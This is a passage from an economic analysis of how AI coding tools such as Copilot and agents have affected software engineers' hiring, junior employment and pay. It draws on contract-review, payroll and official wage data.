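Autor and Thompson also warn that in chess and Go, teams of a person and a computer briefly beat either alone, until computers no longer benefited from human help. But those games have fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a shop's customers can disagree about what a good invoice page looks like. Most code changes at Google DeepMind also still needed a person's help in October 2026. For now, the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor on whether engineers are necessary, but not on how many will be needed.

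The simple model, in which elastic demand means that pay keeps rising with productivity, assumes that every piece of software still needs some of an engineer's time. If agents could eventually do the whole job, that assumption would fail, and the price of software would depend on the cost of running the agent. If an agent could do one engineer's work for $10,000 a year, few customers would pay an engineer $150,000 to do it, however much software they wanted.

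### Predictions for pay, jobs and tool knowledge

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once. Some entries in the table are inferences, because not every source covers pay, employment and tool knowledge.

| Mechanism | Junior pay | Senior pay | Employment | Value of tool knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper software, elastic demand | Rises | Rises | Rises | No separate prediction |
| Cheaper software, inelastic demand | Falls | Falls | Falls | No separate prediction |
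| AI supplies the expertise a job required | Falls | Falls if that expertise was their advantage | Rises as more people qualify | Falls |
| AI removes only lookup and routine work | Rises for the few who qualify | Rises | Falls | Falls for details, rises for design judgement |
| Junior work no longer pays for training | Falls, or firms hire fewer juniors | Rises later, as experienced engineers become scarce | Falls, starting with juniors | Rises for knowledge beyond AI's level, which fewer people learn |
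| Skills go out of date faster | Holds up better than senior pay | Grows more slowly | More people leave mid-career | Fades sooner |
| People still decide and deliver | Falls for those who only write code | Rises if judgement is scarce | Rises if demand is elastic | Lasts where engineers need it to check work |
| Agents also decide and deliver | Falls | Falls | Falls | Mostly disappears |

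## Hiring and employment after firms adopted coding tools

Large firms hired far fewer technical workers in 2024 than in 2022. Coding tools spread through those firms over the same period, but interest rates also rose, and many employers had overhired during the pandemic. Employment records can help separate these causes, because some can be linked to the date a firm bought an AI tool.

### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

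Raymond and Dillon combined GitHub's records of Copilot purchases with employment data that Revelio Labs compiles largely from LinkedIn profiles. The data cover January 2021 to June 2025. The average firm had about 8,300 employees, roughly one in eight of whom did technical work such as writing software, testing it or running servers.

Simple comparisons between firms that eventually bought Copilot and firms that never did give conflicting results. Relative to the others, the eventual buyers' technical hiring fell by about 10% after ChatGPT's release, but their technical workforce grew by about 7%. Both results come largely from the boom of 2021, when the future buyers expanded faster. Their hiring then had further to fall, but they kept the people they had already hired.

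The same problem could affect other studies of adopters. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites a study in which firms' employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI. That may be because growing firms are more likely to buy it.

GitHub launched Copilot for enterprises in January 2023. Raymond and Dillon compared firms whose first GitHub contract review after the launch came early with firms whose first review came later. They took the review dates from GitHub's December 2022 sales records.

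The two groups had similar hiring rates, industries and shares of software engineers before the launch. Firms in the early group were larger, because GitHub's salespeople had tended to sign the biggest customers early in the year. Allowing for different trends among larger and smaller firms barely changed the results. Firms don't seem to have bought Copilot in anticipation of a review. In each month before the review, about 4% of firms that didn't have Copilot bought it, and the rate jumped in the month of the review.

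### From a review to the effect of Copilot

A year after their review, firms were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than firms still waiting for a review. That understates Copilot's effect on firms that bought it, because the review didn't change most firms' decisions about buying it. Some already had Copilot, and others still didn't want it.

The Wald ratio corrects for this by dividing the review's effect on hiring by its effect on adoption. It is the same kind of scaling that Cui and colleagues used when many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. With the paper's quarterly estimates, the calculation is:

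$$\frac{\text{effect of a review on hiring}}{\text{effect of a review on adoption}} = \frac{-0.073}{0.215} = -0.340$$

Copilot reduced quarterly technical hiring by 29% (the estimated effect is −0.340 in logarithms, and *e*<sup>−0.340</sup> is 0.71). A firm that would have hired 55 technical workers in a quarter hired about 39. Dividing the monthly estimates, −0.079 by 0.193, gives an effect of −0.409, or a somewhat larger fall of 34%.

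These figures apply only to firms that bought Copilot because of the review. They may not hold for enthusiasts that bought it immediately.

| Hires | Review's effect on hiring (log) | Review's effect on adoption | Wald ratio | Copilot's effect on hiring | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technical workers | −0.073 | 0.215 | −0.340 | 29% fewer | 61% fewer to 9% more |
| Junior software engineers | −0.108 | 0.211 | −0.513 | 40% fewer | 72% fewer to 1% more |
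| Experienced software engineers | −0.034 | 0.211 | −0.160 | 15% fewer | 56% fewer to 64% more |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +0.050 | 0.238 | +0.212 | 24% more | 22% fewer to 122% more |

The ratios match the paper's inputs, apart from small rounding differences. However, all four intervals are very wide and include zero. The 29% is the best single estimate, but a fall of 10% or 50% would also fit the data.

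The method also assumes that a review affects hiring only by prompting a firm to buy Copilot. But a firm might review its contracts and cut hiring at the same time because it is setting its budget. To check, Raymond and Dillon moved each review date back a year, to before the launch, and found no significant effect on hiring. This test is weaker than it seems, because it follows firms for only two quarters after the review, while the actual fall appears mostly in the third and fourth. After two quarters, the estimated fall was 3% in the test and 5% in the real data, and neither was clearly different from zero.

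A check on accountants is more convincing, because nearly all the firms employed them and a general budget cut would probably have reduced accountant hiring too. Accountant hiring didn't fall after reviews.

Firms don't seem to have laid people off. The number of technical workers who quit or lost their jobs showed no clear change after a review, and the monthly data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. But when the estimate is scaled up to the firms that bought Copilot because of the review, the interval runs from 28% fewer departures to 89% more. The evidence against layoffs is therefore fairly good for reviewed firms overall but poor for these adopters.

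The total technical workforce hardly changed, as expected from the size of the hiring cut. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. Hiring 7.6% fewer would leave it with about 16 fewer workers after a year, or 2% of its technical workforce. Chen and Stratton, who studied a different set of firms, also found no clear effect on employment.

Firms had about 14% fewer technical vacancies open a year after a review, though this estimate is imprecise. The time they took to fill a vacancy didn't clearly change, so they probably wanted fewer people and weren't just struggling to find suitable ones.

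### Fewer junior software engineers

To find out which jobs were affected, Raymond and Dillon used a language model to estimate how much of each job consisted of coding, based on LinkedIn job descriptions from before Copilot's launch. The four jobs counted as code-intensive are software engineering (47%), application development (36%), data engineering (33%) and testing (22%). The estimates were lower for other jobs, at 19% for infrastructure engineering, 15% for cybersecurity, 7% for systems engineering and 5% for design engineering, which includes hardware.

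Junior hiring fell in code-intensive roles but not in the others, and experienced hiring showed no such pattern. After a review, junior hiring in the four code-intensive roles fell by about 16% relative to the other four, with an interval of roughly 7% to 25%. The evidence for this contrast is much stronger than for any single row of the table, and a general hiring freeze would be hard to reconcile with it.

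Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into code-intensive roles. The estimates imply that adoption reduced the share to 52%.

Raymond and Dillon use a simple identity to explain why firms might hire fewer juniors even if Copilot makes them more productive:

$$L = \frac{mT}{a}$$

The number of workers a firm needs in a group is *L* = *mT*/*a*, where *T* is the total number of software tasks, *m* is the share that the group does, and *a* is the number of tasks each worker completes. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a year, juniors do 40% of them, and each junior completes 40, so the firm needs ten juniors. With Copilot, the firm takes on 1,100 tasks and each junior completes 44, but senior engineers now do some of the simple coding, so the juniors' share falls to 30%. The firm then needs only 7.5 juniors, even though each junior is more productive and there is more work overall.

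More software work would raise demand for juniors and seniors alike, so it can't explain why their hiring diverged within the same role. Either AI saved more labour in junior jobs or firms moved work between the two groups. The researchers suggest that junior coding tasks are easier to separate from the rest of the job. A junior might be asked for a function that totals an order, while a senior engineer writes code as part of designing the whole payment system. The study has no data on individual tasks, so it can't confirm this. Managers may also have cut junior hiring because of what they expected AI to do later.

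Firms don't appear to have moved the work to India, where more than half of them already had technical staff. The estimated fall in hiring was slightly larger there than at home, but the data are too sparse to support a strong conclusion.

### More experience among senior hires

The number of experienced software engineers firms hired didn't clearly change, but their backgrounds did. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, about 1.3 more years had passed since new hires in this group earned their bachelor's degrees than would have otherwise. Economists call the time since graduation "potential experience" because the data don't show whether the person worked throughout it. The share of these hires with a master's degree or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Among junior hires, neither measure clearly changed.

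Firms also hired about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside. The number of these jobs they filled with their own staff didn't fall, perhaps because people who already know a company's systems are better able to check AI-written code.

The estimated increase of 1.3 years is probably too high. It compares all reviewed firms with those still waiting, but the review changed the decision of only about a fifth of the reviewed firms. If Copilot caused the whole increase, new hires at that fifth would have had more than six extra years of experience, while experienced engineers averaged fewer than nine years to begin with. The interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 years, and an effect near the low end is more plausible. Graduation dates were also missing for about half of the job records. Still, the direction of the effect matches the job adverts, in which employers asked for more experience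 for the same job titles.

### What the infrastructure result says about cloud work

Infrastructure engineers set up and run the servers, networks and databases that other people's code depends on, and in many companies this includes most of the cloud configuration. After firms adopted Copilot, their hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers didn't fall, and the best estimate is that it rose 24%. Copilot at the time mainly completed code and answered questions about it, which would have saved infrastructure engineers little time if coding was only a fifth of their job. Extra code also needs servers to run on, so it could create more work for them.

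But the interval includes falls of up to 22%, and the estimate combines infrastructure engineers with systems engineers, whose jobs involve even less code. It also counts hires, so it can't show which skills employers valued. If Copilot made the syntax of permission rules less important and design judgement more so, the number of hires might stay the same. A software engineer who configures AWS one day a week also appears in the data only as a software engineer.

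The most serious limit is that the data end in June 2025, a month after GitHub introduced an agent that works alone. The business versions of Claude Code and Cursor for large firms came out later that year. This matters because an agent that writes a Terraform file, runs the planning command and corrects its own errors does much more of an infrastructure engineer's work than autocomplete did.

US employers were still advertising for systems engineers in July 2026. CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026) cites figures from CompTIA, a technology trade association, showing that systems engineers had the second-highest number of US technology job adverts that month, at 34,454, after software developers at 46,082. One month's count can't show whether demand would have been higher without agents.

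### Young workers in payroll records

Payroll records extend a year further, into the period when agents were common. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, and divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

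From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed group and 6% overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

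The difference in employment came from hiring, as it did at the firms that bought Copilot. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much as other young workers did. Base pay diverged much less than employment.

Software developers belong to the most exposed group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll series monthly, showed the same age pattern among them in October 2026. Since ChatGPT's release, employment had fallen substantially among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly among the next-youngest groups, and grown among older developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the fall among young developers at 20%.

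How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether people in different occupations mostly delegate whole tasks to Claude or work through them with it. In occupations where delegation was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points more. Collaborative use had no clear association with young workers' employment, but it was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40.

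The payroll study is weaker evidence of cause than the contract reviews because it relies on exposure scores instead of purchase records. ADP's firms are also larger than average. In a national survey by the US Census Bureau, young people's employment growth from 2022 to 2024 differed by only 2 percentage points between the most and least exposed groups, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The gaps in the two sources were much closer for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. Most of the disagreement came from education, health and public administration, so it probably matters less for software.

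### Other explanations for the slump

The two largest effects of AI in these studies are on young people in jobs that involve a lot of code or other written knowledge. Other changes that might also explain these effects reached the same people at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these by adjusting for characteristics of each occupation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was in the group most exposed to AI than in the least exposed group.

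| Adjustment | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Technical hiring at the firms Raymond and Dillon studied started to fall in March 2022, the month the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive to invest in projects that pay off later, including new software. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations fell after rates began to rise but before ChatGPT came out.

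Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and that adjusting for this sensitivity hardly changed the gap. The gap also kept widening after rates began to fall. But their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how software companies responded in 2022.

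The critics seem to be right about the timing of the early part of the slump. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, with the fullest set of adjustments, the decline in occupations exposed to AI became statistically significant only in 2024, and other factors probably caused the earlier declines.

Software hiring had an unusually large boom before the slump. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) shows that software vacancies on the job site Indeed more than doubled by 2022, then fell to about 35% below their early 2020 level by February 2025, when vacancies in all occupations were 10% above their early 2020 level. CIO Dive reports that Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, attributes part of the fall in technology hiring to overstaffing during the boom. A change in US tax law in 2022 may have added to the fall by preventing companies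 from immediately deducting software development costs.

The payroll gap seems to be more than a correction, because it kept widening after exposed occupations had returned to their earlier position. In the longer payroll series, young workers' employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had erased the earlier gain by November 2022, and the remaining 17 points took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level.

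Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found much the same gap when they left out technology companies or computer occupations. This is a good reply for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't help much with software, because a result for customer service staff and bookkeepers can't show that young developers' jobs would have recovered from the boom without AI.

**Remote work.** New employees learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so remote work could make beginners less attractive to hire. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work considerably weakened the link between AI exposure and falling junior employment. In the payroll data, accounting for it made little difference, and a gap also appeared in jobs that people can't do from home.

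Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They think the results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job adverts, and defined juniors by job level instead of age. The two possible causes, AI and remote work, may also be connected, since companies that adopted remote work seem to have been more likely to adopt AI later.

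Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees cuts the gap by half or more and makes it statistically uncertain. Something other than AI may have affected graduates. For example, the pandemic disrupted their education, so employers may have found them less well prepared. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of written, standardised knowledge people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

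We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because hardly any occupations combine low AI exposure with a high share of graduates. But in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which poor university preparation can't easily explain. The payroll study provides less evidence against the education explanation than against the other three rival explanations.

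### Copilot's share of the fall in hiring

Contract reviews avoid many of these problems because they compare firms facing the same interest rates at the same time. Raymond and Dillon used their estimates to calculate how much of the hiring slump Copilot could have caused. Average quarterly technical hiring at the firms fell from 55.3 people in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024, a drop of 29%. Copilot's estimated effect was also 29%, but the match is a coincidence.

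| Assumption | Hires lost to Copilot per quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm changed by the average effect of a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Copilot affected only firms that bought it because of a review | 3.1 | 19% |
| Copilot affected every firm that bought it equally | 8.1 | 51% |

The last assumption is the boldest, because firms that bought Copilot on their own initiative may have responded differently. Even with that assumption, the researchers conclude that a contraction across technical occupations accounts for at least half of the drop in hiring since 2022. Its causes could include interest rates, over-hiring and the tax change, but also AI that firms or employees used in other ways.

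These shares are only approximate limits. If enthusiastic early buyers cut hiring by more than 29%, Copilot's share would be above 51%. The calculation also assumes that firms without Copilot hired as many people as they would have if no firm had it. But some of the juniors whom large firms turned away may have found jobs at smaller ones, so the market-wide loss of junior jobs could be smaller.

Blaming AI for the whole slump in hiring up to 2024 could therefore overstate its effect by a factor of two, and perhaps by much more. Agents may have had a larger effect since then, but nobody has yet published a comparable experiment on them.

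### More vacancies, fewer young developers

Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research group, found that US adverts for software developers rose by almost 15% between late February 2025 and mid-2026, while adverts for all jobs fell by 7%. Software adverts rose from a very low starting point and were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level.

The rise in software job adverts began around the launch of Claude Code. Adverts for other occupations with high AI exposure, which had fallen the most, also recovered. Elastic demand for software could explain this pattern, but so could an ordinary recovery, since the occupations that fell furthest had the most room to rebound. Software's share of adverts also grew in most of the other large economies that Indeed studied, though not in Germany or France.

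More recent reports differ on whether the recovery is continuing. CompTIA (2026) found that US employers' demand for technology workers reached a three-year high in September. But in November, *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported that demand for engineers had stalled and that most growth in technology jobs was outside software. Rachitsky's data cover openings at technology companies worldwide, whereas CompTIA counts adverts from all kinds of US employers, including manufacturers and banks. Both could be right if more of the demand is now coming from outside the technology industry. The wider US job market had also improved by then. According to Inside INdiana Business's *US job openings rose to 7.7 million...* (2026), vacancies in October were at their highest level since May 2024.

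Young developers have gained little from the recovery, partly because few of the new vacancies are for them. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software adverts between May 2025 and May 2026. The other 29% came from less senior roles, including some for engineers with several years' experience. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37% of the increase, and many of these were presumably senior too.

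The number of employed developers aged 22 to 25 can keep falling even when companies hire more of them than the year before, because about a quarter turn 26 each year and others change career. Suppose 1,000 have jobs and 35% leave the group each year, so employers must hire 350 to keep employment steady. If they hire only 250, employment falls to 900. The next year 315 leave, so even if hiring rises 16% to 290, employment falls again, to 875.

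Vacancies also don't always lead to outside hires. A company may fill a job with someone it already employs, and the firms that adopted Copilot seem to have done this for more of their experienced roles. A company may also advertise with little intention of hiring, which AI has made easier by reducing the work of writing an advert.

The two sets of data don't cover the same employers, either. Indeed's data include adverts from new companies, while the main payroll series follows only firms that have existed throughout, so it would miss any young developers who now start their careers at companies founded since 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they let firms enter and leave the data, but very small companies are still rare in ADP's records, and start-ups built around AI seem to prefer small teams of experienced people.

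## Wage data: has the software premium changed?

Large firms that adopted coding tools hired fewer junior engineers, but hiring records don't show what happened to engineers' pay. Official US figures show that the typical developer still earns far more than the typical worker, though the gap has narrowed slightly since 2019. Studies that compare occupations by AI exposure have produced conflicting evidence on whether AI has lowered pay, and none measures the software wage premium directly.

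### Developers' pay in official figures

The US government estimates pay for each occupation from a large survey of employers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, the median developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, 2.67 times the median worker's $50,980.

The 2019 figures cover developers and software testers together. Testers earn less (a median of $104,300 in 2025), and comparing the combined figure for 2019 with the developers' figure for 2025 would exaggerate the growth in pay, so the table uses the combined group in both years. The other hourly medians come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

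| Group | May 2019 | May 2025 | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers and testers | $51.69 | $64.44 | +24.7% | −0.7% |
| All workers | $19.14 | $24.51 | +28.1% | +2.0% |
| Managers | $50.80 | $60.83 | +19.7% | −4.6% |
| Business and financial staff | $33.57 | $39.74 | +18.4% | −5.7% |

The last column uses the consumer price index, which rose by about 25.5%, from 256.1 in May 2019 to the 321.5 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) reported for May 2025. The Bureau's median annual wage for developers and testers was $107,510 in 2019, or about $135,000 in 2025 prices. The actual 2025 median was $134,040, so the typical developer or tester lost about $900 a year in purchasing power, while the typical worker gained about $1,000.

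The ratio of developers' and testers' pay to all workers' pay fell from 2.70 to 2.63. But the ratio to managers' pay rose from 1.02 to 1.06, and the ratio to business and financial staff's pay rose from 1.54 to 1.62. The median for all workers rose fastest, probably because low-paid jobs got the largest percentage raises after the pandemic.

The managers' figure may understate the raises that individual managers got, because the number of managers grew from 8.1 million to 11.1 million and many of the added jobs may be relatively low-paid. Narrower occupations are less prone to this problem, and pay also rose slightly more for developers and testers than for some of these. Median pay rose by 22% for marketing managers and 23% for human resources specialists.

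Most of the rise in developers' pay came before ChatGPT. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median for developers, excluding testers, at $127,260 in May 2022. Over the next three years, their pay rose by 6.9% and prices rose by about 10%, so their pay fell by about 3% after inflation. In the last of those years, the median for developers and testers combined rose by 2.0%, while prices rose by 2.4% and the median for all workers rose by 3.0%.

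Among software publishers, which employ about a tenth of developers, median developer pay rose from $149,990 in 2024 to $164,550 in 2025, or almost 10%. In the other four industries that employ many developers, including finance and manufacturing, it rose by between 1% and 2%. A one-year change in one industry could be a fluke, but the national median doesn't show such large differences between industries.

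The Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced a new estimation method with its May 2021 figures, so a small change in the ratio since 2019 may come partly from the method. Each estimate also combines three years of survey answers. The May 2025 figures use answers from as early as November 2022, adjusted to 2025 pay levels, so a sudden change in the market may take a few years to show fully.

The survey also leaves out bonuses that aren't tied to production, and its list of included pay doesn't mention company shares. Both can be a large part of an engineer's pay at a big technology company. If such a company froze salaries but doubled its share awards, the official figures would show only the freeze.

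### From a ratio to a premium

The ratio of 2.63 doesn't account for differences in education, experience and location, so it isn't the software wage premium. In May 2022, for example, developers earned an average of $234,540 around San Jose, in Silicon Valley, and $100,020 in rural Kansas.

To estimate the software wage premium, economists need data on individual workers. They can then fit an equation like this one:

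$$\ln w = \alpha + \beta S + \gamma_1\,\text{education} + \gamma_2\,\text{experience} + \gamma_3\,\text{location} + \varepsilon$$

Here *w* is a worker's pay, *S* is 1 for software engineers and 0 for everyone else, and *ε* is the part of pay that the equation doesn't explain. The premium is *e<sup>β</sup>* − 1. If *β* were 0.29, engineers would earn about 34% more than workers with the same education and experience in the same place.

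Suppose software engineers earn $134,000 and all workers earn $51,000, but graduates with similar experience in the same cities earn $100,000. The premium is then 34%, and most of the raw gap comes from education, experience and location.

The raw ratio can also change while the premium stays the same. If pay in shops and warehouses rises enough to lift the median for all workers from $51,000 to $54,000, the ratio falls from 2.63 to 2.48, even though engineers still earn 34% more than comparable graduates.

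The official tables can't supply this estimate because they record pay by occupation, not by each worker's education and experience. Developers' pay rose relative to that of managers and business staff, many of whom also have degrees, which is slight evidence that the premium held up until 2025. But those jobs are also exposed to AI, so developers could keep their lead over them even if AI lowered pay in all three groups.

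### Pay in occupations exposed to AI

Comparing more and less exposed occupations can help detect such a loss. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) makes this comparison for US industries that rely on office and professional work, such as information, finance and professional services.

Their analysis of the official data covers 431 occupations in 37 industries from 2018 to 2025. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

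$$\ln w_{ojt} = \alpha_{oj} + \lambda_{jt} + \beta_t A_o + \theta_t R_o + \varepsilon_{ojt}$$

The outcome is the inflation-adjusted median hourly wage in occupation *o*, industry *j* and year *t*. *A* is the occupation's AI exposure, and *R* is how common remote work was in its job adverts before ChatGPT. *α* allows for permanent differences between jobs, and *λ* for anything that affected a whole industry in a given year. The main result, *β<sub>t</sub>*, measures how pay in more exposed occupations had changed since 2022 relative to pay in less exposed ones in the same industry.

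For 2025, *β* was −0.083. The 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure were about 0.6 apart, so moving from the 10th to the 90th was associated with 4.9% lower pay (*e*<sup>−0.083 × 0.6</sup> ≈ 0.951).

Azar and colleagues also studied starting wages, using Revelio Labs data on new positions at individual firms through June 2026. The data allow a comparison of occupations within the same firm and year, so a firm that froze pay for everybody would not affect the result.

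| Year | Median pay of all workers in the occupation | Starting wages in new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.2% lower (not statistically significant) | 3.9% lower |
| 2024 | 6.7% lower | 4.1% lower |
| 2025 | 4.9% lower | 7.7% lower |
| 2026 | No data yet | 10.8% lower |

The table shows the change in pay associated with moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure in each dataset. In both datasets, pay in more and less exposed occupations had followed similar paths before ChatGPT. The 95% intervals run from about 6% to 15% lower for starting wages in 2026 and from about 1% to 9% lower for median pay in 2025.

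The estimated fall in median pay since ChatGPT depends heavily on how occupations are weighted. High- and low-exposure occupations differ in many ways, so the researchers gave more weight to jobs that made the two ends of the exposure range more alike. With these weights, the estimated average fall is 4.6%. Without them it is about 1.3%, and with another version of the weights it is almost 7% but less certain. The estimates fairly consistently show a fall, but the official data don't settle whether it was trivial or substantial.

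Starting wages also fell less when the researchers weighted every combination of firm, occupation and city equally, regardless of how many people it hired. The average fall since 2022 was then about 2.5% instead of 5.8%. This is partly because starting wages fell more than twice as much at firms with over 250 employees as at those with fewer than 50.

Azar and colleagues found no detectable effect on employment in the official data, and concluded that AI's early effects appear in pay before they appear in the number of jobs. But the employment estimate is very imprecise, which weakens that conclusion. The estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of more than a quarter to a rise of about 10%.

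All these results are relative changes across many occupations, including accountants and customer service staff, rather than estimates for software engineers. Software engineers' starting pay could have held steady while customer service pay fell sharply. A relative fall of 10.8% could also come from faster raises in less exposed occupations, without anyone's pay going down.

### Losses by level and age

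The wage loss was largest in junior positions. By 2026, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure was associated with 7.5% lower starting wages in junior positions and 3.2% lower starting wages in mid-level ones. The estimate for senior positions was 1.8% lower, but the interval runs from about 5% lower to 1% higher, so Azar and colleagues didn't detect a loss for senior workers but can't rule out a moderate one.

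Starting wages fell for junior workers in all three age groups, and the estimated drop was largest for those over 40. Someone who switches to software at 45 and takes a junior job may face the same weak market as a new graduate. In mid-level positions, the losses were concentrated among people under 40.

The overall fall of 10.8% is larger than the fall at any of the three levels, so it can't be an average of them. This may be because new positions in exposed occupations became lower-ranked on average, but that would be odd when other studies found that firms cut junior hiring most. The estimates also use different sets of jobs and different weights, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

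Pay fell most in the information industry, which includes software publishers. It fell about half as much in professional services, which includes computer systems design. These estimates cover every occupation in each industry, so they include a software publisher's accountants and salespeople as well as its engineers.

### Fewer moves between employers

People often get a raise by changing employers, or by showing their current employer an offer from another. Azar and colleagues found that job-to-job moves became less common in exposed occupations. They counted a departure as such a move if the person started another job within 90 days.

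Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure was associated with a fall of 2.8 percentage points in the share of workers who made such a move each year, more than a quarter of the pre-ChatGPT average of just under 10%. Departures without a new job didn't clearly change. Total departures fell at every seniority level and in every age group, including among senior workers, whose starting wages showed no detectable loss.

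This matches the payroll records, in which young workers in exposed occupations also became less likely to leave their jobs. Fewer job moves could help explain how pay can weaken without layoffs. For example, an engineer earning $150,000 might normally get an offer of $165,000 after three years. Without that offer, the engineer keeps the same job and salary but misses the raise, which doesn't show up in unemployment figures.

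However, the drop in job moves doesn't show why the offers stopped. AI may have reduced demand for the work, or employers may have become more selective. Workers worried about AI may also have become more cautious about leaving secure jobs.

### Employers' power over pay

An employer has more power to hold down pay if fewer people leave when it pays less. Economists measure this with the elasticity of separation, the percentage change in departures when pay changes by 1%. Azar and colleagues estimated it from the wages that firms posted in adverts and the job histories in about 34 million worker records. Firms may raise pay because people are leaving, which would distort the estimate. To avoid this, the researchers predicted each job's pay from how generously the firm paid people in other occupations.

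In the most exposed fifth, 1% higher pay was associated with about 5.2% fewer departures before ChatGPT and 2.9% fewer afterwards. In the least exposed fifth, it was associated with 1.9% fewer departures before and 1.4% fewer afterwards. Workers in exposed occupations therefore remained more responsive to pay than others, but their responsiveness fell the most.

To translate this into pay, the researchers used a standard textbook model. In this model, the value that a worker adds exceeds the worker's pay by a fraction *ν*, called the markdown:

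$$w = \frac{V}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{2\,|\eta|}$$

*V* is the value the worker adds and *η* is the elasticity of separation. In the most exposed fifth, the markdown rose 75%, from 9.7% to 17.0%. A worker who adds $109,700 a year would have earned $100,000 before ChatGPT and about $93,800 afterwards, with no change in productivity.

But the model implies a smaller loss for the most exposed workers than for the least exposed. The markdown rose proportionally less in the least exposed fifth, from 26.7% to 36.9%, but that rise implies a fall in pay of about 7.5%, compared with 6.2% in the most exposed fifth. Employers' greater power over pay, measured this way, therefore can't by itself explain why pay in the most exposed jobs fell relative to the least exposed. Azar and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration, and they point out that falling demand for exposed workers would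 also leave those workers with fewer outside offers.

### Base pay and pay growth

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records that occupations exposed to AI adjusted through employment rather than base pay, which changed much less.

Unlike the Revelio data, payroll records show what employers actually paid. But base pay excludes bonuses, so total pay could fall even if base pay doesn't. Average base pay also covers only people who have jobs. If employers hire half as many beginners and choose the strongest applicants, the average may hold steady even though a typical graduate would now get a worse offer or none.

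Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found no overall relationship between AI exposure and pay growth since late 2022 across 205 occupations. Davis then checked whether the relationship depended on the experience premium, the difference between experienced and entry-level pay in the same occupation. The median premium was 40%. It was below 10% for jobs such as fast-food cook and above 100% for lawyers and insurance underwriters.

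In occupations with no experience premium, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with pay growth 0.28 percentage points lower. At the median premium, the difference was a negligible 0.05 points. At the 90th percentile, pay growth was 0.2 points higher. If *P* is the experience premium in percent, these results imply roughly:

$$\text{difference in pay growth} = -0.28 + 0.00575\,P$$

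The difference becomes positive in occupations where experienced workers earn about 49% more than beginners. This fits the theory that AI replaces textbook knowledge and makes practical experience more valuable, but the effects are small. Even if the 0.2-point gain is annual and lasts three years, it totals only 0.6%. The loss in occupations without an experience premium is also more certain than the gain in those with a large one.

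Davis reports that average weekly wages in computer systems design, an industry that builds and runs computer systems for other organisations, rose by 16.7% from fall 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally. Wages in the tenth of industries most exposed to AI rose by 8.5%, so computer systems design was unusual even among exposed industries.

The 16.7% covers all of the industry's employees, not just developers. In May 2022, software developers made up only about 21% of them, and the rest included managers, support staff and salespeople. Median pay for developers in the industry rose 1.7% between May 2024 and May 2025, less than inflation. An average can also rise because a few people get very large raises, which may not change the median at all.

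### How the mix of workers changes average pay

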